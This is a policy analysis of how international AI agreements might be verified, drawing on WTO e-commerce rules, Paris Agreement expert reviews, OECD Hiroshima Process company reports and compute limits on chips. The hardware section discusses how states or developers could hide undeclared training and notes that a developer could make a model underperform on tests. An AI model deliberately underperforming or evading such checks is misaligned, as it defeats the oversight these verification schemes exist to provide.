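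Adding the agreement to WTO rules requires consensus, which its supporters have not obtained. On 28 March 2026, a group of 67 members adopted interim arrangements to apply it among themselves. The group includes China, Japan, Britain and the EU, but not the United States or India. The agreement will take effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 more would be enough.

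The participants were aiming to bring the agreement into force in mid-2027, according to the freight company Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Some are still consulting domestically. Switzerland's consultation runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

Other members dispute whether the group may use the WTO's institutions. India and Pakistan raised the matter in July 2026, and the United States stated that the text is "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive the acceptances, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

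Under the interim arrangements, appeals go to arbitration until the Appellate Body works again, so a party can't block a ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. But the agreement also adopts the WTO's security exception, which would bring with it the arguments about who may judge a claim of national security.

### Duties on downloads and the status of data

Trade law has not settled how to classify a downloaded model. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions" but did not define the term. They renewed this moratorium for most of the next 28 years while disagreeing about what it covered. Jose distinguishes three readings.

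Suppose a French company sends a model's weights to a customer in Indonesia. On the narrow reading, the moratorium covered only the signal that carried the file, so Indonesia could have charged duty on the model's value. On an intermediate reading, it covered products once sold in physical form, such as films and software, and the weights might count as software. On the broad reading, it covered everything sent electronically, including the model's answers if the company kept the weights in France and sold the customer remote access.

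Indonesia took the narrow view and created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods in 2018, but kept the rate at zero. No other WTO member is known to have done the same. The moratorium was a political commitment that members could not enforce through dispute settlement.

It lapsed in March 2026, when ministers in Yaoundé could not agree on how long to extend it. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. According to Jose, Brazil and Turkey wanted the usual two years, and the United States held out for nearly five. Turkey said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO General Council's October meeting ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

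Smaller groups have filled part of the gap. Members of one coalition, which numbered 23 in May, promised not to charge each other such duties, and the e-commerce agreement will include the same promise among its parties. Both promises use the broad reading.

None of this settles whether an electronic transmission is a good or a service, which could matter for AI commitments. If a set of weights is a good, the WTO's rules against restricting exports apply to it, and a state might need the security exception to fulfill a promise to keep certain models from certain countries. If supplying the weights is a service, the state's obligations depend largely on which services it has agreed to open.

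To charge duty on a downloaded model, customs officers would have to identify the file and determine when it entered the country, where it came from and what it was worth. An inspector checking whether a model's weights had gone to a forbidden buyer would need much of the same information, and governments have not built a customs system that collects it.

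## The Paris Agreement's national reports and expert reviews

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each state sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions but must report on its progress under common rules, and a team of independent experts reviews the report. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty report to each other, but nobody outside the reporting government checks what it sends. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it now has 194 parties, including China, Russia and the EU.

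### Voluntary targets and compulsory reports

An earlier climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. China had no limit because it counted as a developing country. American politicians objected that this would put their economy at a disadvantage, and the United States never ratified the protocol (Perlo, 2025, *After Paris*).

The Paris negotiators gave up on imposing targets and let each state write its own, called a nationally determined contribution, and choose the base year and unit of measurement. Each state must submit a new contribution every five years but has no legal duty to achieve it. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a 2025 discussion paper from the American think tank C2ES, says that reporting and review are legally binding. The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to report.

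The obligation comes from Article 13 of the agreement (reproduced by IGES, a Japanese research institute), which calls for a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" system that respects national sovereignty. This is probably why governments that rejected a common target accepted common reporting, since a bad review could embarrass them but not deprive them of money or market access.

### One cycle of reporting and review

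The cycle starts with an inventory, in which a government estimates its country's emissions from power stations, vehicles, factories, farms and waste, and how much its forests absorb. The detailed rules are in *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), whose secretariat runs the review system. Every state must use the 2006 inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, and enter its figures in common tables.

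Two of the rules would suit other kinds of reporting. Instead of leaving a cell blank, a state must enter a code showing that the activity does not occur in the country, that nobody has estimated the emissions, that they appear elsewhere in the tables, or that the figure is confidential. A state that changes its method must recalculate earlier years, so that the new method does not look like a cut in emissions.

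The inventory is part of the biennial transparency report, which each state submits every two years. The state also picks indicators for its target, such as total emissions or emissions per unit of economic output, and updates them in each report. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they have given to poorer ones.

The next step is the technical expert review. The secretariat chooses a team from a roster of experts nominated mainly by governments, balancing members from developed and developing countries. The team can visit the country, meet in one place to review several countries together, or work remotely. States should have a visit for their first report and for at least two reports in any ten years, though a developing country that lacks capacity may choose a group review instead. In one of the first visits, a team spent five days in Andorra in May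 2024.

The reviewers send questions, and the state normally has two weeks to answer. It then has a month to comment on the draft review, or three months if it is a developing country that needs longer. The reviewers issue a "recommendation" where the report breaks a mandatory rule and an "encouragement" where it falls short of an optional one. The secretariat publishes the final review. States can mark information as confidential, and the UNFCCC has a code of practice for reviewers who handle it.

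Other governments then submit written questions, and the state answers these and further questions at a session during the UN climate meetings. Campaigners and other observers may watch but not ask questions. *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) reports that at the June 2026 session, governments asked Canada, Japan, Mexico, Sweden and others about progress towards their 2030 targets, and asked Britain how it would achieve the cuts it still needed. A state that has not reported within a year of the deadline must still take part, using whatever other climate documents it has submitted.

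Finally, a compliance committee of twelve elected specialists opens a case automatically when a state misses a required report. If a state's report has serious and persistent faults, the committee needs that state's consent to take up the matter. It can talk to the government, help it find support, recommend a plan and publish findings of fact, but it cannot impose a penalty.

### What reviewers may not judge

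According to C2ES, reviewers may not make political judgements. They may not assess whether a state's target or domestic policies are adequate, or whether a rich country has given enough support. They also may not question a developing country's claim that it lacks the capacity to follow a particular rule.

Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020 and promises to emit no more than 150 million in 2030, but its existing policies would already keep it to 120 million. The reviewers can check whether the 100 million figure is right and whether the country is on course to meet its target. Their report will show good progress, but they are not allowed to say that the target requires nothing beyond existing policies.

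Many developing countries have targets that depend on conditions, such as receiving enough foreign money. Under draft guidance in UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), the state itself assesses whether those conditions were met, and review teams should not judge this. If the state reports that the money did not arrive in full, the team should not assess progress towards that target unless the state asks it to.

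Under the Paris Agreement, states promise to report and to pursue a target they choose themselves. They declare the facts, and outside experts check them, mostly by reading documents and meeting officials. The experts have no right to enter a power station or seize a file. They judge whether a report follows the rules, and the compliance committee judges whether a required report is missing. Nobody judges whether the target was good enough, and missing it is not a breach. A state that fails to report can expect letters, a consultation and an offer of help.

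### How a reviewer can check a figure

A review on these terms is still worth something, because emissions figures are unusually easy to reconstruct. Most lines of an inventory come from one multiplication:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{activity data} \times \text{emission factor}$$

The activity data measure how much of an activity took place, such as how much coal a country burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit of that activity releases.

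Take a country whose power stations burn 10 million tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal in a year. The IPCC's default figures are 25.8 gigajoules of energy per tonne of this coal and 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. The coal contains 258 million gigajoules, so the inventory line is

$$2.58 \times 10^{8}\ \text{GJ} \times 94.6\ \text{kg/GJ} \approx 24.4 \text{ million tonnes of CO}_2 .$$

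Now suppose the government reports only 20 million tonnes. A reviewer can divide that by the energy to get the implied emission factor, which is 77.5 kilograms per gigajoule. This is below the IPCC's range for this type of coal, which is roughly 90 to 100 because the carbon content of coal varies only within limits. The government may have made a mistake, or it may have an explanation, such as equipment that captures some of the gas. The reviewer can find the discrepancy from the office and ask the government about it.

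A government that wanted to cheat would do better to understate how much coal it burned, but that figure can be checked against other records. The amount burned should roughly equal what the country mined and imported, minus what it exported and put into storage, and the countries that sold it coal have their own customs figures. To hide 2 million tonnes, a government would have to adjust several sets of statistics, including some kept by other countries.

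The guidelines also keep arguments about method out of the reviews, because scientists settled the default factors in advance and governments accepted them. A state may use its own factors if they fit its circumstances better, but it must explain them. Without that requirement, two countries that burned the same coal could report quite different emissions, and a reviewer could not easily show that either was wrong.

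Other figures are much less certain. Methane from cattle depends on breed and feed, and the carbon in a forest depends on how its trees grow and die. States therefore have to estimate how uncertain their figures are, though developing countries that lack the data may describe the uncertainty in words.

### Measurements that do not depend on the state

Emissions also leave evidence that no government controls. Gases mix into the atmosphere, where monitoring stations measure their concentrations, and satellites can detect large methane leaks at individual sites. Scientists can work backwards from such measurements to estimate emissions.

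The results sometimes contradict what governments have reported. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. China and India, which made most of that refrigerant, started programmes to destroy the gas in 2015. In *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions*, Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that emissions had instead risen, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. At the conversion rate used in national inventories, that equals nearly 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

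Stanley and colleagues thought it likely that the reported cuts had not fully happened, or that factories were making undeclared refrigerant. They could not tell from the global total which explanation was right. To find out which country a gas came from, scientists need stations downwind and a model of the winds, and the answer is less certain. Atmospheric measurement is better at showing that some reports must be wrong than at identifying whose, but most verification systems can do even less about undeclared activity.

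These measurements need steady funding. A draft text from the November 2026 climate talks, UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2026), noted threats to long-term observation networks and declining support for them.

### The first round of reports

The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024. According to C2ES, 88 states met the deadline. Later counts come from UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) and its *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft declaration for the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The conference never adopted the declaration. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it at the end of the talks, and it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

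| Date | First reports submitted | Expert reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 88 | 3 |
| End of September 2025 | 110 | 40 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 140 | 112 |

The last row means that about 72% of the parties have reported, but many of the others don't have to. By July 2026, a year and a half after the deadline, 105 of the 119 states with a duty to report (88%) had submitted everything required, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That rate compares well with the record on WTO subsidy notifications, although governments had had much less time to file those.

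In 2025 the compliance committee opened 208 cases, most of them over new targets that states had not submitted, and wrote to the governments concerned. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 75 new targets and 13 of the missing mandatory reports arrived. The letters may have prompted some of these submissions, though a major climate conference in Brazil in November 2025 also put pressure on governments. By July only ten more targets and one more state's mandatory reports had come in, so the governments that still haven't submitted theirs may need more than a reminder.

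The secretariat has published review reports more slowly than teams have completed reviews. By the end of September 2025, teams had completed 40 reviews and the secretariat had published reports on 11 of them. By the end of May 2026, it had published only 17 review reports on developing countries' first reports, according to UNFCCC (2026).

Reviews also take a lot of people. The 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 involved 225 experts, EnviroNews Nigeria reported, or nearly eight per review. At that rate, 140 reports need almost 1,100 places on review teams every two years. Enough people have qualified to fill those places, but experienced reviewers and money seem to be in short supply. C2ES counts some 5,000 experts who passed the examinations in 2023 and 2024, while Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) puts the number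 of certified reviewers at 1,700. But only a little over 300 took part in the first 50 reviews. The lead reviewers, who head the teams, wanted more practical training for newcomers, and the secretariat's plans for 2027 depend on extra funding.

One answer has been to review countries together. In May 2026 a team in Kigali, Rwanda, reviewed a group of the least developed countries, and the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to hold more group reviews elsewhere.

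Reviewers have had the most difficulty reviewing progress towards targets. According to UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026), review teams developed different practices because states define their targets in so many ways, and 87 lead reviewers agreed on common guidance in May 2026. Some states had chosen indicators that did not track their target. Many with conditional targets had not described the conditions. Others had left out required tables or submitted them in the wrong format.

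UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) collects developing countries' accounts of preparing their reports. Many countries relied on a handful of trained officials, lost knowledge whenever one of them left, and paid foreign consultants to do the technical parts. Funding came project by project, often after long delays. Small island states complained that the reporting software was better suited to large emitters. An AI reporting system would probably face the same shortage of trained staff, since few governments employ many people who understand how developers train models.

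A UN synthesis of the reports, published in October 2025, found that 50 countries, with well over half of global emissions, had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets, according to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 assessment from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, considers the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that the public question sessions attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than the system's designers had expected. Such attention matters more in a system without penalties, which depends on people noticing the results.

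The United States will not be part of the next round. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that President Trump withdrew the country from the agreement during his first term and again in his second. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, a year after the government gave notice. The United States left even though the agreement could not have punished it for missing its target, so removing penalties may attract members but does not guarantee that they stay.

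For everyone else, second reports are due on 31 December 2026. The compliance committee expected that, after the November meetings, 108 states would still be waiting for a question session on their first reports, so the two rounds will overlap. The data will also be old, since an inventory submitted in December 2026 need only cover emissions up to 2024. This delay hardly matters for coal plants that run for forty years, but an AI report with the same delay would describe models that most customers had stopped using.

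### Proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement"

Several writers have suggested copying this arrangement for AI. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, which former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio published in Pearls and Irritations in 2026, is one of the more detailed proposals. Palacio likes the climate agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad membership, but thinks that rivals who do not trust each other also need the testing and limits found in nuclear treaties.

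States would agree on what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced) and on thresholds for closer scrutiny. They would have to report incidents, protect model weights and use shared standards for evaluation. Independent testers would examine any system that posed a risk to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. Companies would have duties as well as states. (Some already publish reports under a voluntary G7 scheme.)

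Adding independent testing and penalties addresses real weaknesses, but removes much of what made the Paris Agreement acceptable to governments. Paris reviewers read documents that governments prepare. Independent testers would need access to the models, which developers and their governments guard much more closely than coal statistics. Governments also joined the Paris Agreement partly because it has no body that can impose consequences. An AI agreement with strict testing and penalties might well be better, but the Paris Agreement's wide membership is not evidence that states would join it.

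Harvard International Review raises the opposite worry, that an AI agreement would copy Paris too closely. States that expect no consequences can set weak targets, or impressive ones they don't intend to meet, and still benefit from other countries' efforts. They may also hesitate to criticise each other for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

The climate record gives this objection some support. According to UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report*, national targets in 2026 left collective progress substantially off track. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, is more positive in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026). He says the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if states carry out all their current pledges. Cheaper solar panels might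 have achieved much of that reduction anyway, and the 2.6°C figure assumes that states keep promises they have no duty to keep. Still, the agreement probably made some difference. Some critics want closer scrutiny within the climate system. Bossi (2026), in *COP31*, proposes a standing panel to examine governments' conduct between conferences.

Free-riding could do more damage in AI than in climate policy. If ten countries emit equal amounts and nine of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 45% even if the tenth does nothing. But if nine developers test their models carefully and the tenth publishes the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, the nine may have prevented very little harm. Not all AI risks work this way, since fraud, for instance, probably grows with the number of poorly protected models. For the most severe risks, though, wide participation with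 modest commitments is less useful than it is for emissions.

One advantage for an AI agreement is that few countries can build the most advanced models. Perlo points out that Russia, Brazil and India contribute substantially to global emissions but seem unlikely ever to dominate AI. An AI agreement could therefore start with a handful of states, if they included the United States and China. Perlo also argues that governments need not wait for experts to agree about the risks, since climate conferences began years before there was a strong scientific consensus.

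That seems right for starting negotiations, but not for reviews. The IPCC produced its first inventory guidelines in the mid-1990s, about twenty years before the Paris Agreement, and reviewers can work quickly today because scientists had already settled how to count emissions. Harvard International Review finds that most experts who compare AI with climate favour an AI equivalent of the IPCC over a treaty. Such a body might be more useful for writing agreed measurement methods than for summarising research.

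### What AI has in place of the tonne

An AI version of the IPCC would first have to decide what to count. Climate reports count tonnes of carbon dioxide, which reviewers can calculate from fuel records and governments can add up across countries. A tonne also has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted.

National inventories convert other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes, which reflects its warming effect over a century. Over twenty years the figure would be 84, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly. So even the climate unit involves a choice about which harms matter, though every country makes the same choice and physics limits how wrong the conversion rate can be.

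There are at least three candidates for AI: training compute, scores on tests for dangerous abilities, and the number of reported incidents.

| | Tonne of CO₂ | Training compute | Score on a risk test | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the figure? | Yes, from fuel records | Partly, from chips and electricity | Only with access to the model | Only those that someone notices |
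| Can states add it up? | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the incidents are alike |
| Does the same amount do similar harm? | Roughly | No | No | No |

Training compute looks most like the tonne, since it is a physical quantity that developers can total, though how well outsiders can estimate it is a technical question. Its link to risk is much looser. If better methods let a developer get the same abilities from $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations that once took $10^{26}$, the reported figure falls by 70% but the danger stays the same. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the same training compute but very different safeguards. A thousand new users of a downloaded model also increase the possible harm without adding any training compute.

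Test scores are closer to what people fear, but adding a score of 40% on a hacking test to 30% on a biology test makes no sense. Also, once most models score near the maximum, evaluators need a harder test, and the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Evaluators could partly fix this by running the older models on the new test too, much as the Paris rule on recalculation does for emissions data, but developers would have to keep the old weights.

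Incidents are counted after the harm has occurred. A rise in the count may also reflect only better reporting, and one very serious incident can matter more than a thousand small ones.

A combined index would not solve this, because somebody would have to decide how to weigh cyberattacks against steps towards a biological weapon. Climate negotiators could rely on physicists for the conversion rates between greenhouse gases, but no comparable science exists for AI. Governments that disagree about the risks would choose weights that favoured their own developers.

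AI also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where anyone can measure the total emissions from all countries, including HFC-23 from undeclared factories. An undeclared training run uses electricity and chips, but it does not add to any global quantity that scientists in another country can measure.

Without a common unit for AI risk, states could not set a worldwide limit and work out whether their national promises add up to it, but they could still check each promise separately. Paris reviewers do this for targets not measured in tonnes, using the indicator each state chose to track its progress. For example, a state might promise that outside evaluators will test every model above a certain size before release, then report that developers released eight such models and evaluators tested six. A reviewer could compare the eight with the models on sale and ask to see the six test reports.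 Models that developers used only internally would be much harder to count.

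## The Hiroshima Process reports by AI companies

AI companies already submit reports somewhat like the national reports under the Paris Agreement, but no experts review the companies' reports. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in 2023, a company answers standard questions about how it manages the risks of its AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers.

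### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By December their ministers had adopted a code of conduct that encourages developers of advanced AI to take eleven actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the fullest study of the scheme from outside the OECD.

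The code is voluntary, and at first nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring and asked the OECD to work out how, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025 and asked for the first reports by 15 April. Thirteen companies had already pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025).

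### The questions and what happens to the answers

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven groups:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
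6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. wider benefits, such as education and development

Only one question requires a yes or no answer, and the rest are answered in free text. A company might explain how it tests a model before release, whether it uses outside experts, or how it stores its weights. No question covers how many models the company trained, how much computing it used or what any model scored on a test. A reader therefore has few figures to compare with other records, whereas a climate reviewer can make that comparison for coal.

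Each company decides how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole business. Before submitting the form, it ticks a box confirming that the information is accurate and truthful. The OECD publishes the report in full under the company's name and states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies send. Companies must leave out anything confidential, so a report contains only what a company is willing to tell its competitors.

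OECD staff then summarise the practices the reports have in common. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covered the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to an OECD summary (2025), many of the organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices.

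Under the Hiroshima Process, a company promises at most to follow a voluntary code, and its report describes current practice without committing the company to continue it. The company supplies the facts itself, nobody checks them, and the scheme gives nobody access to anything beyond the published text. The scheme has no body to judge compliance and sets no consequence for a false answer, a departure from the code or a failure to report, though a false public statement could still breach consumer-protection or securities law in some countries. Companies that report can appear under the scheme's brand, but Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) points out that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

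### Who reports

The OECD introduced a new version of the form in May 2026, and the count starts again from there.

| Date | Version of the form | Reports | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2025 | Original | 19 | 7 |
| September 2025 | Original | 20 | 7 |
| End of 2025 | Original | 25 | 9 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.0 | 31 | 9 |
| 30 November 2026 | 2.0 | 35 | 9 |

The OECD encourages annual updates, but only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by the end of November 2026. That is 64%, close to the share of Arms Trade Treaty parties that promptly filed their reports for 2025, although those governments are legally required to do so.

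Much of the growth came from France, where organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new form. The French organisations include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may be useful to similar businesses but add little to what outsiders know about the most capable models. Among developers of large models, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google reported in both years, and the Canadian company Cohere joined them in 2026.

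No Chinese developer has ever reported, nor have Meta or xAI. Bogen and colleagues write that, to be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This seems to exclude Chinese companies, whether or not they want to take part.

Pledges have not reliably predicted which organisations report. When the OECD (2026) launched the new form, it listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it. Six months later, about 20 of them had used it. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not, while Anthropic reported although it was not on the list.

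### Two answers about model weights

One of the security questions covers how a company protects its most valuable secrets (for example, by limiting access to unreleased model weights), how often it reviews its security, and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Anyone checking a promise to keep weights away from certain users would want to know all of this.

The OECD published Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), on the evening of the deadline. OpenAI answered this question in several paragraphs, while Anthropic answered it in one sentence, referring readers to two sections of its website.

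| What a reader might want to know | Anthropic's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach unreleased weights? | Not stated | Only people whose roles require it |
| How often does the company review its security? | Not stated | Continuously, with an outside audit at least once a year |
| Does it look for insider threats? | Refers to a web page on the subject | Yes, with a dedicated team |
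| How many people have access to the weights? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who were the auditors, and what did they find? | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's report is a dated description of the company's security. Critics could quote it if it later emerged that hundreds of people without a clear need had been able to copy the weights. But "people whose roles require it" could mean ten employees or a thousand, and the answer does not show whether the controls work.

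Anthropic's website may well describe measures for protecting its weights that are as strong as OpenAI's, so the short answer is evidence of how Anthropic reports but little evidence of how good its security is. However, Anthropic can change its website. Someone who follows the reference today reaches the current version of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, and would need an archived copy to find out what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. Anthropic answered more than thirty of the 39 questions mainly with references like this.

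Some claims are easier to check because they name an outsider whom readers can ask. OpenAI says in its report that METR, an independent evaluator, tested its o1 model's ability to work autonomously and carry out AI research. Anthropic's answer to the corresponding question again refers readers to the website, which may name outside testers, but the report names none.

### What studies of the reports found

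Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the scheme. They found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often described their procedures without making clear which ones they already used and which they were planning or trying out. They wrote about safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores.

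The reports are also hard to compare. They range from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could find that one described its tests of a single product and the other described its ethics committee.

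Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which ask whether a company does something but not what it does. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also links the "wide variance" between reports partly to the loose format. The companies' choices mattered too. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny, which could have written the most detailed answers, gave less detail than smaller organisations and pointed to documents they had published elsewhere.

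Companies may also have written for different readers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* lists five audiences that shaped their reports, among them international bodies and policymakers. A company writing for a regulator has reason to include different information from one trying to impress customers. According to Bogen and colleagues, the Tokyo study's proposal to rank or score the reports also met objections. These are understandable, since a score would reward length or polish unless somebody first checked the content. They also suggest that the companies in this scheme would resist a stricter one.

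### The revision of 2026

Version 2.0 deals with several of these complaints. After a trial with organisations from seven countries, the OECD now distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use AI, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. It also simplified the form for small businesses and added questions about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026).

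The boxes let OECD staff count practices as well as describe them. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from December 2026, reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 said they had specific ways to identify the risks, and eight described assessing the whole system, including both the model and the tools and data an agent can reach.

These figures are more useful than a general statement that many companies take agents seriously, but they still only count claims. A company that has assessed its agents once and one that does so before every release might be counted the same way. The other 18 organisations may also assess the whole system but not mention it.

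None of the OECD's announced changes adds an outside check. Bogen and colleagues had recommended the modest step of showing which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who did the work, when, and what they found. The OECD's disclaimer that it does not verify reports still applies to the new version. The next OECD analysis will draw on reports received by 15 January 2027.

### What the reports are good for

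Supporters see the scheme as a foundation. The OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* argues that a shared template gives governments and companies a common vocabulary, and that voluntary rules can adapt faster than law. It compares the scheme to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet and the standard risk disclosures of large financial institutions.

Both comparisons leave out an important difference in the pressure to comply. A computer that ignores the internet's technical standards cannot connect properly, so its owner has an immediate reason to follow them. Large banks disclose their risks under binding rules, and supervisors can examine their books. A company that writes a vague Hiroshima report faces no such difficulty.

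The argument about cost is stronger. A company that already keeps records for the EU's AI Act can reuse many of them. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of these match at least partly, which is about 46% of the whole form. Participants have also said that preparing the reports benefited them internally, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and other researchers. Bogen and colleagues mention clearer responsibilities and the discovery of gaps in company policy, so reporting could improve a company's conduct even if no outsider reads the report.

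A company with something to hide may not take part, or may report only in generalities. Bogen and colleagues, who broadly support the scheme, warn that people may regard the reports as public relations unless there is evidence of how companies carry out what they describe. They suggest that governments and large customers could take good reports into account when awarding contracts or funding. This would give companies a reason to write good reports, but also a reason to exaggerate, so it would work much better with some checking.

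Reviewing company reports the way the Paris Agreement reviews climate reports would not require many people, at least at first. Climate reviews have used nearly eight experts each. Teams of that size would need about forty places a year to review only the reports from the five or so developers of large models. Reviewers could ask OpenAI for the name of its auditor and the date of the last audit, and ask Anthropic to put its answers in the report itself. Companies could refuse or leave, and some probably would. Even with full cooperation, reviewers without independent technical evidence from the chips and data centres would mostly be comparing one company document with another.

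## Technical checks on chips, data centres and training runs

Researchers have looked for independent evidence on AI development mostly in the chips that train and run the models. Baker and colleagues split the checking of declared and undeclared computing into four tasks:

1. confirm that the developer produced its declared models in the way it says
2. test whether those models comply with the rule
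3. rule out large undeclared uses of the declared data centres
4. rule out large data centres that nobody declared

A cheater will choose the task that inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

### Why researchers measure compute

Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and they use a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues argue that this makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. A model's capability can be seen only by testing it, and a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator did not find the right way to bring it out, or that the developer made the model underperform.

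The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second and a utilisation of 40%, together perform $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days.

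Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them would forbid training runs above a fixed size, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. With the same illustrative chips, a developer would reach these limits after the following times:

| Limit (operations) | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
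| $10^{24}$ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| $10^{25}$ | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| $10^{26}$ | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| $10^{27}$ | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

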